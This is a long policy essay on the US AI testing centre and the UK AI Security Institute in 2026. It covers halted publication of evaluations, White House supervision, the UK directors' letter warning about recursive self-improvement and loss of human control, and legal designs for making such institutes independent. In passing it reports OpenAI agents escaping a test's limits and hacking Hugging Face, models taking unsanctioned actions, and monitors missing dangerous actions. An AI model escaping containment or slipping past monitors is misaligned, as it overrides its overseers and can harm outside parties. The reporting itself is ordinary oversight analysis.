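Paul Christiano, a scientist well known for worrying about extreme risk, stayed at the centre through all these changes, at least until July 2026, when Transformer's article listed him as head of AI safety. His appointment had reportedly upset NIST staff in 2024. The administration kept him even though it had removed "safety" from the centre's name.

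### The June executive order and the halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks AI companies to let the government test their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The companies can refuse, as they could under the centre's existing agreements.

In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd described how the order divides the work (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, none of whom works for the Commerce Department, would develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide which models it covers. The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments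 with developers and researchers.

The centre's role in this system is unclear. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. In August the White House met its deadline for a testing framework, but it had not announced the framework's contents or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By October Reuters was reporting that the centre had a part in the framework, but did not specify what part.

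On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of these officials. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together. In her quoted statement, she neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

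The same sources said that White House officials had told the centre to remove a May announcement about testing models from Microsoft, Google and xAI. Transformer also reported that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Testing continued, and the centre still shared its results with other agencies.

The two July evaluations show that the halt was partial or temporary. The assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so staff were still editing it more than a month after the reported order to stop. The order may have applied only to American models, or officials may have approved exceptions. The centre seems to have published no evaluation between 23 July and 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

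No public list shows which reports the centre finished but withheld. Readers could reasonably have expected a fuller assessment of Kimi K3, since the institutes called the July one preliminary. They could also have expected scores for political content, which the Action Plan had specifically requested. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on CCP narratives, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered cyberattacks. The Action Plan's phrase "as appropriate" gives the centre some freedom to withhold such scores, but nobody has explained why it did.

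### What Congress asked

Budd had asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed with the administration that the security risks were serious, but argued that public evaluations helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. The July evaluations appeared within a month of his letter, though it is not known whether the letter made any difference.

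On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the CCP, sent Lutnick a more critical letter. Khanna (2026) asked four sets of questions:

- why the White House had removed Burns and Fall, why the centre had taken down information about its testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports;
- how the department would respond to Kimi K3's security problems and prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models;
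- how it would manage the risks of advanced Chinese models while the centre had no permanent director;
- whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and disinformation.

Khanna's letter is inconsistent about how Fall left. It says early on that he resigned but later repeats reports that the White House had ousted him. Fall and the department had confirmed only that he had resigned.

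Khanna asked the Commerce Department for a reply by 1 September, but it does not appear to have published one. It could have answered him privately, though its record makes that less likely. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, and she set a new deadline of 6 November (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Khanna and Lofgren are both in the House minority, which normally cannot force a department to hand over documents.

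Five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration in August, asking how the government decides to restrict access to advanced models and arguing that the process needed to be backed by legislation (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). None of the questions MeriTalk described was about the centre's missing reports.

### The third name and the White House

The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The new name also puts "innovation" before "standards", which his instruction did not require. This might reflect a change in priorities or an attempt to keep the initials close to the old ones. Lutnick had published his reasons for the 2025 renaming, but the government does not seem to have issued a similar explanation for the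 third name.

The change in who supervises the centre could matter more. On 12 October Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, relayed a story from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions about AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

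In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two unnamed former officials said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They did not mention a formal transfer. One of the two reports relied on current officials and the other on former officials, so some such arrangement very likely existed. It is uncertain how formal it was and whether it covered more than three people.

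The Information also cited a senior Commerce official who said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around April. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage it when he reportedly stopped its publications in June. The Wall Street Journal's sources had described the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. Both accounts can be true, because Cairncross could have accepted Lutnick's invitation and then taken more control than Lutnick expected. Both rest on anonymous sources with an interest in how the dispute looked.

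### Possible reasons for the silence

Of the possible reasons for the June halt, secrecy best fits the timing. The order to stop reportedly came a week after Trump called for a classified testing process, and was meant to last while the government set that process up. Public scores can help an attacker choose a model, and companies share unreleased models with the centre in confidence. But these concerns do not justify withholding every result. In July the government let the centre publish its finding that Kimi K3 could break into weakly defended networks, which is about as sensitive as a public summary can be. Confidentiality agreements with American companies also do not prevent the centre from publishing tests of Chinese models that anyone can download.

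Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Pleasing the industry is a weak explanation for the June halt, because OpenAI was urging officials to preserve the centre's power, and the people behind the halt wanted national security to count for more. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, had applied some pressure in the other direction, warning that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. No source has identified a specific finding that officials changed or suppressed.

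There is better evidence that political appointees wanted to control what the government says about AI models, whatever the findings were. A later rule change may have made such control easier. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter complaining that Commerce's new scientific integrity policy of 19 August had dropped earlier commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. In a letter on the same change, Democratic senator Wyden (2026) named NIST among the affected agencies. Ben would now find it harder to argue that withholding a report breaks the department's own rules, though the policy cannot have caused the halt, which came ten weeks earlier.

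The director's vacancy cannot explain the June halt either, because Fall was still in the job, but it could help explain the silence after July. Raman had two organisations to run and may have preferred to leave contested decisions to a permanent director. But he had the authority to publish, because the head of NIST approves research papers under the department's communications order. The vacancy also did not stop publication immediately, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out three days after Fall confirmed his resignation.

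Funding is the weakest explanation for the timing, because the centre had the same $10 million budget in the years when it published the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 evaluations. A small budget still limits how many models the centre can test, and the Associated Press reported that some staff had left. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the centre, which would mean the centre had perhaps a few dozen people. If several of them moved to classified work, few would be left to write public reports.

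Most likely, security officials stopped publication in June because they wanted both secrecy and control, then allowed two reports on Chinese models. The vacancy and the reorganisation probably made it harder to resume publication. This explanation depends heavily on anonymous accounts, and a reply to Khanna's letter could change it.

### The case for moving closer to the White House

The centre had little power before the White House became more involved. No company or agency is legally required to follow its advice, and its tests apparently had little influence on the June decision about Anthropic's models. An evaluator who can brief the president's advisers directly may prevent more harm than one who publishes a careful report that nobody in government reads. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

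Britain offers some support for this argument. Transformer wrote that the UK institute had more influence across its government, and noted that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their 2026 models listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. But the UK institute has far more money and staff, so its closeness to the prime minister may not explain the difference. It had also kept publishing its research, which suggests that a testing body can advise a head of government and still publish.

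The promised money is uncertain because Congress sets the centre's budget. Kratsios had already told lawmakers that the centre needed a larger budget, and he would have a stronger reason to press them if its senior staff reported to him. A House bill to establish the centre in law would double its funding, whoever supervised it.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration's wider approach of treating AI safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wanted officials to explain their decisions in public because the consequences affect everyone.

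Closer supervision could also weaken the rules that protect Ben's papers. The Commerce Department's 2008 order bars whoever approves his research from considering its effect on policy, but the order applies to Commerce officials, and neither Cairncross nor Kratsios is one. If Cairncross told Ben's manager to withhold the seven-out-of-ten result, an investigator could find that the order did not cover Cairncross, just as NOAA's policy did not cover the Commerce officials involved in the Hurricane Dorian case.

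## The UK institute from July to December 2026: a public warning about human control of AI

While the US centre was publishing nothing, the UK institute's directors warned a new prime minister that humans might lose control of AI, and he had the warning published. That autumn, the institute was also trying to keep its access to American models, which the White House had reportedly asked companies to withhold from British testers.

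### A new prime minister and an AI minister in Cabinet

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the week of 20 July. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) thought his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities against a more difficult international situation. Shortly before he took office, the journalist Manthorpe wrote in the newsletter *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team was not ignoring AI but did not see it as "a priority in itself".

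Burnham nevertheless let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend Cabinet. Burnham later said he had needed persuading, according to HeadTopics' *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*, which summarises a critical article in the Daily Mail. On 9 September he told the Commons that the appointment had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government. The minister who spoke publicly about the institute's tests could now raise them in Cabinet.

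In August the institute published a report on AI models taking unsanctioned actions in tests. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah wrote to the minister, Narayan, about a real case from July, in which OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient.

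The institute lost a full-time technical leader at the end of September, when Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office attributed the change to personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Nothing in the announcement suggests a disagreement about risk, and someone who had fallen out with ministers would probably not have received two new government roles.

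### The dispute over American models

In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report. It said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release the previous week.

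Other press reports that month, which Reuters relayed in The Indian Express, blamed the American government. They said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute confirmed part of the story in a letter published in September, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. By that account, Anthropic had not singled out the British, but the institute still could not test the model.

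In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his statement does not establish that the institute had obtained Mythos 5.1. He also said that after conversations with the Americans he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access, and the Astra test shows that the institute still had some. The safest reading is that it kept much of its access throughout, lacked at least one important model in September, and may or may not have received it later.

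Narayan acknowledged that Britain's position was weak. He said a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and the US government can ask a company not to share a model with the institute even if the company wants to.

### Whether the need for access softens findings

Suppose Anna has tested an unreleased American model and wants to call her report "A leading model can copy itself". Her manager knows that the company that made it plans to release two more models next year and could decline to share either of them with the institute. He suggests the title "Progress on replication tasks" instead, and Anna agrees because the model's score stays in the report. Nobody at the company has seen the draft.

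Companies also gain from the arrangement, which limits this pressure. They get specialist testing without paying licence fees or fines, and they can tell customers that a government has examined their models. A developer that cut off the institute after an unwelcome report would also face questions about what it was hiding.

There is little evidence that the institute has softened findings to keep its access. It had reported finding ways round the safeguards of every model it examined, a result no company would have wanted publicised. In its September letter, it disclosed Anthropic's refusal while the Cabinet Office was stressing how well the two worked together. However, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July did not name the American models, which would have spared their developers some embarrassment, though the institutes may also have had security reasons for this.

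In the autumn dispute, the White House reportedly wanted to finish its own review first, and gentler British reports would not have met that condition. The dispute is therefore not evidence that the institute lost access because its findings were blunt. But if access depends on the US administration, the institute has a reason to worry about offending it as well as the developers. A report that an American model was dangerous could now cause trouble for ministers who had just negotiated the right to test it. There is no public evidence that this worry changed a report.

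### The directors' letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote Burnham a four-page letter on Sunday 29 November. Its most quoted passages are about how AI companies build new models, how well safety techniques work, and whether people will be able to keep control of AI.

The directors' first concern was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. At present, a model might write much of the code for its successor while engineers choose the experiments and check the results. If the successor could also choose experiments and check results, it could build an even better third model without the engineers. This process could run much faster than a human team, and people would have fewer chances to notice a fault before the next model inherited it.

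AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors concluded from this that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributes those words to the letter, while the Associated Press (2026) attributes them to Burnham, who was probably repeating them. The phrase gives no date, so it would fit a cut in the directors' estimate from twenty years to ten, or from four years to one.

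The directors said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence is a reason not to rely on the techniques for such systems, but the directors were not predicting that they would fail. They also told Burnham that no known method fully ensures that models always act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary of a broadcaster's report.

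The institute's staff had shared these doubts about safety techniques with other researchers in the 2025 research agenda before the directors raised them with the prime minister.

The conclusion, which Burnham read to MPs, is the most heavily qualified of the quoted sentences. The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI systems could gain new abilities more quickly than people learn to supervise and control them, and that the resulting harm could be significant. This belief applies only "on the current course", so it allows for governments or companies to change course.

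Scientists who disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe could sign that sentence. Anna, who puts it at 20%, would accept the sentence, and so would a colleague who puts it at 2%, because both think AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Only someone who thought this practically impossible would have to refuse. The sentence is also about relative speed, and control could fall behind for years without any system escaping it. If monitoring tools catch 95% of a model's dangerous actions this year and 80% of its successor's next year, oversight has fallen behind, but people can still switch the successor off.

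The directors' letter to Burnham described the possible harm in milder terms than the trends report of December 2025. The report had described a catastrophic worst case, while the letter referred to "significant consequences". But the letter was much more direct about who held the view, because two named officials wrote "we believe", whereas earlier official texts had attributed the fear of losing control to unnamed experts.

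The passages that Reuters and the Associated Press quoted contain no probability estimate. Researchers outside government are free to publish one. On the day of Burnham's exchange with Davey, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which builds AI, posted on social media that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. No official at the institute is known to have given a comparable figure in public.

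### From private advice to a public statement

The Civil Service Code requires officials to give ministers their honest view of the evidence, so the directors needed no special permission to write to Burnham. They did need permission to publish the letter, and the prime minister gave it. On Monday 30 November, 10 Downing Street announced that he had asked the institute to release the letter. His office posted it about ten minutes later, and the institute put it on its own website.

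That afternoon Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and the directors had dated their letter the Sunday. Given this timing, the directors very likely wrote it for the hearing, or at least knew that he would use it there. In the evening his office published his own two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

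Burnham used the directors' conclusion to support his plans for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain leads in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit that November. He proposed four principles, or guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
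- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, including in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The plans also gave the institute a larger diplomatic role. It was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had already set aside another £500 million for cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much of that would go to the institute.

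Burnham's own language was less cautious than the directors'. He told MPs that "we're at the tipping point" at which AI could become a technology that causes significant harm, and his office wrote that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". A tipping point suggests a sudden change that is hard to reverse, while the directors had described a possible gap that could widen gradually. But Burnham also read out their words "highly uncertain" and told the committee that the future was not "all doom".

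Burnham also linked the warning to a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. His office thought the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. Even if they did use AI, people misusing AI tools is a different danger from AI systems escaping human control. The attack gave Burnham a reason to act on cyber defence, but it added almost nothing to the evidence for the directors' conclusion.

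### What publication proves

The letter shows that putting "security" in the institute's name in February 2025 did not stop its directors from writing about loss of control, or the government from publishing what they wrote. Peter Kyle's Munich speech and the institute's later research had already made this likely, but a signed letter to the prime minister is clearer evidence than either.

The letter's publication is much weaker evidence that staff can speak freely. If Burnham had planned to spend his G20 year attracting investment from AI companies, the directors could have sent him the same four pages, and he could have read them, thanked the directors and kept the letter private. The public would have seen the institute's usual test results and might have concluded that its leaders were not especially worried. Publication therefore shows that the directors' view suited the prime minister,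 or at least did not inconvenience him, but not what would have happened if he had disliked it.

The directors' letter reached one committee the day after they wrote it, but the institute took almost two months to offer another committee a meeting date. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. According to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the institute did not confirm the request until September, and then proposed a date in the recess, when MPs would be away. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The delay may have had an innocent cause, since the government was breaking up the institute's department that summer.

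Politics most clearly decided whether the letter was made public. Burnham's interest could well have affected its timing, length and choice of subject too, but is unlikely to have produced the directors' opinion. The institute had published very similar statements while Keir Starmer was prime minister and AI was, by most accounts, a minor concern for Burnham. The directors also wrote that they remained highly uncertain, which they would have had little reason to do if they were trying to please a prime minister who wanted a dramatic warning. The letter is therefore good evidence of what its two signatories believe.

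### Reactions up to early December

Commentators mostly asked why Burnham had taken so long. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected several of their responses. The Financial Times described a "significant shift" in a prime minister for whom AI had seemed "largely peripheral" when he took office. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought Burnham might deserve credit for changing his view, but criticised him for needing a cyberattack and a letter from officials to do so. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July.

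Andrew McDonald of Politico came closest to saying that the warning served a political purpose, writing that Downing Street felt it needed to "show that it has a grip on the issue". That is plausible, because Burnham had been under pressure since September. Besides Davey's and Onwurah's questions, he had received a letter from Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. But McDonald's comment was about Downing Street's motives for speaking out and does not imply that the directors exaggerated. None of the commentators in The Week's collection accused them of that.

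HeadTopics' summary of the Daily Mail article overstated the directors' warning. It said they had warned that AI systems "have advanced beyond meaningful human control", but they had written that capabilities could advance faster than control, and had stressed their doubts even about that. An institute can't make newspapers repeat its caveats, and a manager who remembers the coverage may be slower to approve the next warning.

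Other critics wanted more than Burnham's four principles. In July, PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* had urged a much stricter policy, arguing that even the creators of the most advanced systems might be unable to control them reliably. Robert Booth of The Guardian was more hopeful about diplomacy and thought Burnham could soon shape the world's response. Washington is probably the main obstacle. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with the position of President Trump, who wants to win the AI race against China and had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

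The heads of the leading American companies were closer to the directors' view. On the day Burnham published the letter, Amodei called for the US government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, in response to the risk of recursive self-improvement. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". The letter put little of the institute's access at risk, because the companies it depends on were giving the same warning. A blunt finding about one company's unreleased model would put that access at greater risk.

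## Whether the institutes should be independent of ministers and presidents

A prime minister chose to make the UK directors' warning public, while White House officials reportedly withheld some of the US centre's tests. Critics of this power usually want a law that sets an institute's duties and protects its head from dismissal. Its defenders think elected leaders should control any body whose work affects how much risk the public faces. A government can also compromise by keeping control of an institute's budget and what it studies, but not of its findings.

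### The case for political control

How much risk to accept is a value judgement. Suppose a scientist at one of the institutes runs tests suggesting that a new model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly engineered outbreak from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but would also bring several cancer drugs to patients two years earlier. Her training helps her estimate both effects, but not decide whether the drugs are worth the risk. Unlike her, a minister who makes that choice badly can be voted out.

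This is a strong reason for ministers to decide what to do about the model. It only weakly supports letting them control Anna's report, because voters can judge the minister's choice only if they know about the 2 in 1,000 figure.

Facts and values are harder to separate than that reply suggests. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they decide that the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough, because that depends on how bad a mistake would be. If Anna writes that a model "can copy itself" after seven successes in ten attempts, she has chosen a threshold, and someone more worried about false alarms might have wanted nine. She can largely solve this by publishing the number of successes and attempts. The choice of what to test is more political, so a supporter of independent findings can still accept that ministers should set the remit,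 as long as they do it openly.

Independence could also protect a faction. Few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the same companies or share a view of the dangers, which was the reported complaint about Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024. If no minister could remove them, like-minded researchers might pick the most alarming tests and present their opinions as science, and they would keep their posts after an election. But political control can also put a faction in charge, since a minister who wanted to please AI companies could appoint a director who picked the least alarming tests. Publishing the test methods helps against both kinds of bias.

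An institute that is independent of politicians may instead depend on the companies it tests. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for an industry-led body to oversee frontier AI, similar to the one that oversees parts of American finance. Such a body would shift influence from presidents to those companies.

The practical argument for political control is that governments act on the findings of officials who are close to political leaders. NDTV noted that the Commerce Department took part in Gold Eagle, a White House programme of July 2026 for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, but the US centre did not. However, a law can give an independent body a right to be heard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, cannot enforce its recommendations,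 yet by its own count regulators and companies have adopted about four in five of them.

### The case for independence

Suppose the US centre tests ten models, finds serious problems in four, and publishes only the six clean reports. Every published sentence is true, but readers will think AI models are safer than they are. Readers cannot correct for this because they don't know that four reports are missing. The six reports are still good evidence about those six models if nobody softened them, but readers have less reason to trust them if officials can also change the wording.

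Governments need to keep some results secret, but they can still disclose that a test took place. A public list of completed evaluations, giving only the model and the date, would usually be of very little use to an attacker, and readers could use it to count the evaluations with no published report. Unreleased models might need to be listed after a delay.

The other main argument for independence is that fear can make staff tone down their findings. If Ben sees a director lose the job within days over a previous employer, he may decide that good technical work will not protect him either, and write a blander report. The surveys of climate scientists and health researchers suggest that people do this without being told to. But protecting the director would help Ben only indirectly. A director with a secure five-year term who was convinced catastrophe was near could keep a sceptical junior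 quiet for five years, so staff also need a way to publish sound results that their own director dislikes.

### British promises and proposals

In November 2024, Peter Kyle promised to give the UK institute more independence. In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations on AI and growth published in January 2025, the government also promised to make the institute a statutory body, according to ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. No such law was in place in November 2026, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still relied on the companies' goodwill.

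The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written after discussions with people from industry, universities and civil society, proposed an arm's-length technical body with "operational freedom and limited political control". The body would advise the government, regulators and the public, and have a legal mandate to share relevant information with them while respecting trade secrets. It would not regulate anyone, because companies might then stop trusting it. Five months before Kyle renamed the institute, the paper also cautioned against defining its role solely in terms of national security.

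Two British bodies influenced the proposal. Ministers had meant to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute thought its lack of independence had made it less effective. The better model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data and is legally independent of the health department, but has no regulatory powers.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become a regulator within the science department. The regulator would license any developer that used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model, and its board could order the shutdown of dangerous models. The argument about value judgements applies much more strongly to this proposal than to the Tony Blair Institute's, because a licensing body has to decide how much risk is acceptable, while an institute that only tests and reports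 can leave that decision to ministers.

Parliamentary committees have pressed harder for access and accountability than for independence. In May 2024 the Commons science committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence* urged the next government to name any developer that had refused to let the institute test its models. The committee's current chair, Chi Onwurah, questioned in September 2026 whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A statute could also require the institute's director to give evidence to committees, which would help MPs such as Liam Byrne who have struggled to get a meeting.

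A statute would not fully secure access to American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the interruption in autumn 2026 lasted 17 days. If Parliament had required companies to share their models while the White House was asking them not to, an American company would have had to refuse one of the two governments, probably the British one.

### H.R. 9363

The main American proposal, H.R. 9363, would give the US centre a basis in law but very little independence. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with one Democrat and three other Republicans (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House science committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later (House Science Committee, *Opening Statement*).

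The House Science Committee worked from a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would keep the centre inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint a director with relevant experience. The text sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on dismissal.

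The bill does not protect publication either. Under a clause headed "Optional publication", the director "may" publish evaluations when he or she thinks it appropriate, but could not publish information supplied by a company without that company's consent. The committee adopted amendments that added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that carry out AI research, but none that concerned dismissal or publication.

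Other clauses would strengthen the centre. The director would take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary would also have to report to Congress each year on dangerous abilities that AI systems have or could plausibly gain in the coming years. This would give Ben's forecasts an official purpose, which they lack under the centre's instruction to study "demonstrable" risks, although the secretary, a political appointee, would sign the report.

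The bill's $20 million a year would cover fiscal years 2027 to 2032, although the section would expire five years after it became law. The bill would also let the secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the funding to $100 million and remove the limit of 15, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman thought the funding should perhaps be even higher than Obernolte had proposed. FedScoop reported that a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for three years.

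An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still provide the money in an appropriations act. The stopgap law described in ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* kept agencies at their existing funding levels, so the centre probably had received no increase by the start of December.

H.R. 9363 does not appear to have reached a full House vote by the start of December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they will decide whether a new version advances and could add a duty to publish. Obernolte had been working on a wider AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, but the roundup relays a report that she might go ahead without him.

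### Two existing designs

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official economic forecasts that chancellors once controlled. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives it complete discretion over how it does this work and a right to the government information it reasonably needs. It may not examine what alternative policies would do, so it can report that a chancellor will miss a borrowing target but cannot recommend a tax rise. A similar rule would let Anna's institute publish a worrying forecast but not call for a pause in AI development. This would partly address the fear that the institute would present advocacy as expertise.

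Congress fully separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation in 1974, because investigators often have to criticise that department. The transportation secretary must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, but does not have to accept them.

| | OBR | NTSB | US centre under H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Chancellor, with the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee | President, with the consent of the Senate; at most three of five members from one party | Commerce secretary, through the head of NIST |
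| Term | Five years | Five years | None set |
| Removal | On listed grounds, with the Treasury Committee's consent | For inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | No limits set |
| Publication | Must publish regular forecasts and reports | Must publish a report on each accident it investigates | Director may publish |
| Budget | Treasury sets it, normally for several years | Congress sets it, and gets the board's own request at the same time as the White House | Congress sets it |

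In November 2026, House Republicans proposed the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate cyber and AI incidents. Like the NTSB, the board would look for causes and suggest remedies but would not regulate anyone, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. But it would be part of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, so it would lack the NTSB's separation from the departments it might criticise.

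American courts have made protection from removal much less reliable. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing the single director of a powerful financial regulator. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), it let President Trump keep two dismissed board members out of their jobs while they sued. One of them had served on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which would hear Ben's appeal if he were dismissed. That September, the Court also let Trump keep Rebecca Slaughter off the Federal Trade Commission while she sued, and agreed to reconsider the 1935 precedent that protected commissioners like her. Trump also dismissed the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

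A director of the AI centre who was protected from removal might have a better case than Slaughter. The *Seila Law* majority left room for Congress to protect lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. A cabinet secretary appoints the centre's director, who regulates nobody. But that argument would weaken as the director gained influence over White House policy.

### The removal of a director within days

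Collin Burns lost the directorship of the US centre after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. If the NTSB's rules had applied to the centre, dismissing him for that reason would have been unlawful, because a past job is not a ground for removal. He might still have lost the post, because a president can dismiss someone first and defend the decision in court later, as Brown's case illustrates.

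The OBR's rules offer stronger protection, because a chancellor needs a committee of MPs to agree before dismissing a member. Congress could not copy this for an executive agency, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not take part in removing officials who carry out the laws, except by impeachment. The British Parliament is under no such restriction and could give a committee a veto over the dismissal of the UK institute's director.

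Both designs also require legislators to approve a candidate, which would probably have prevented Burns's four-day directorship. Senators would have asked him about Anthropic before he started, and the White House might then have withdrawn his name. In that case the centre would still not have had Burns as its director, but it would have avoided the upheaval.

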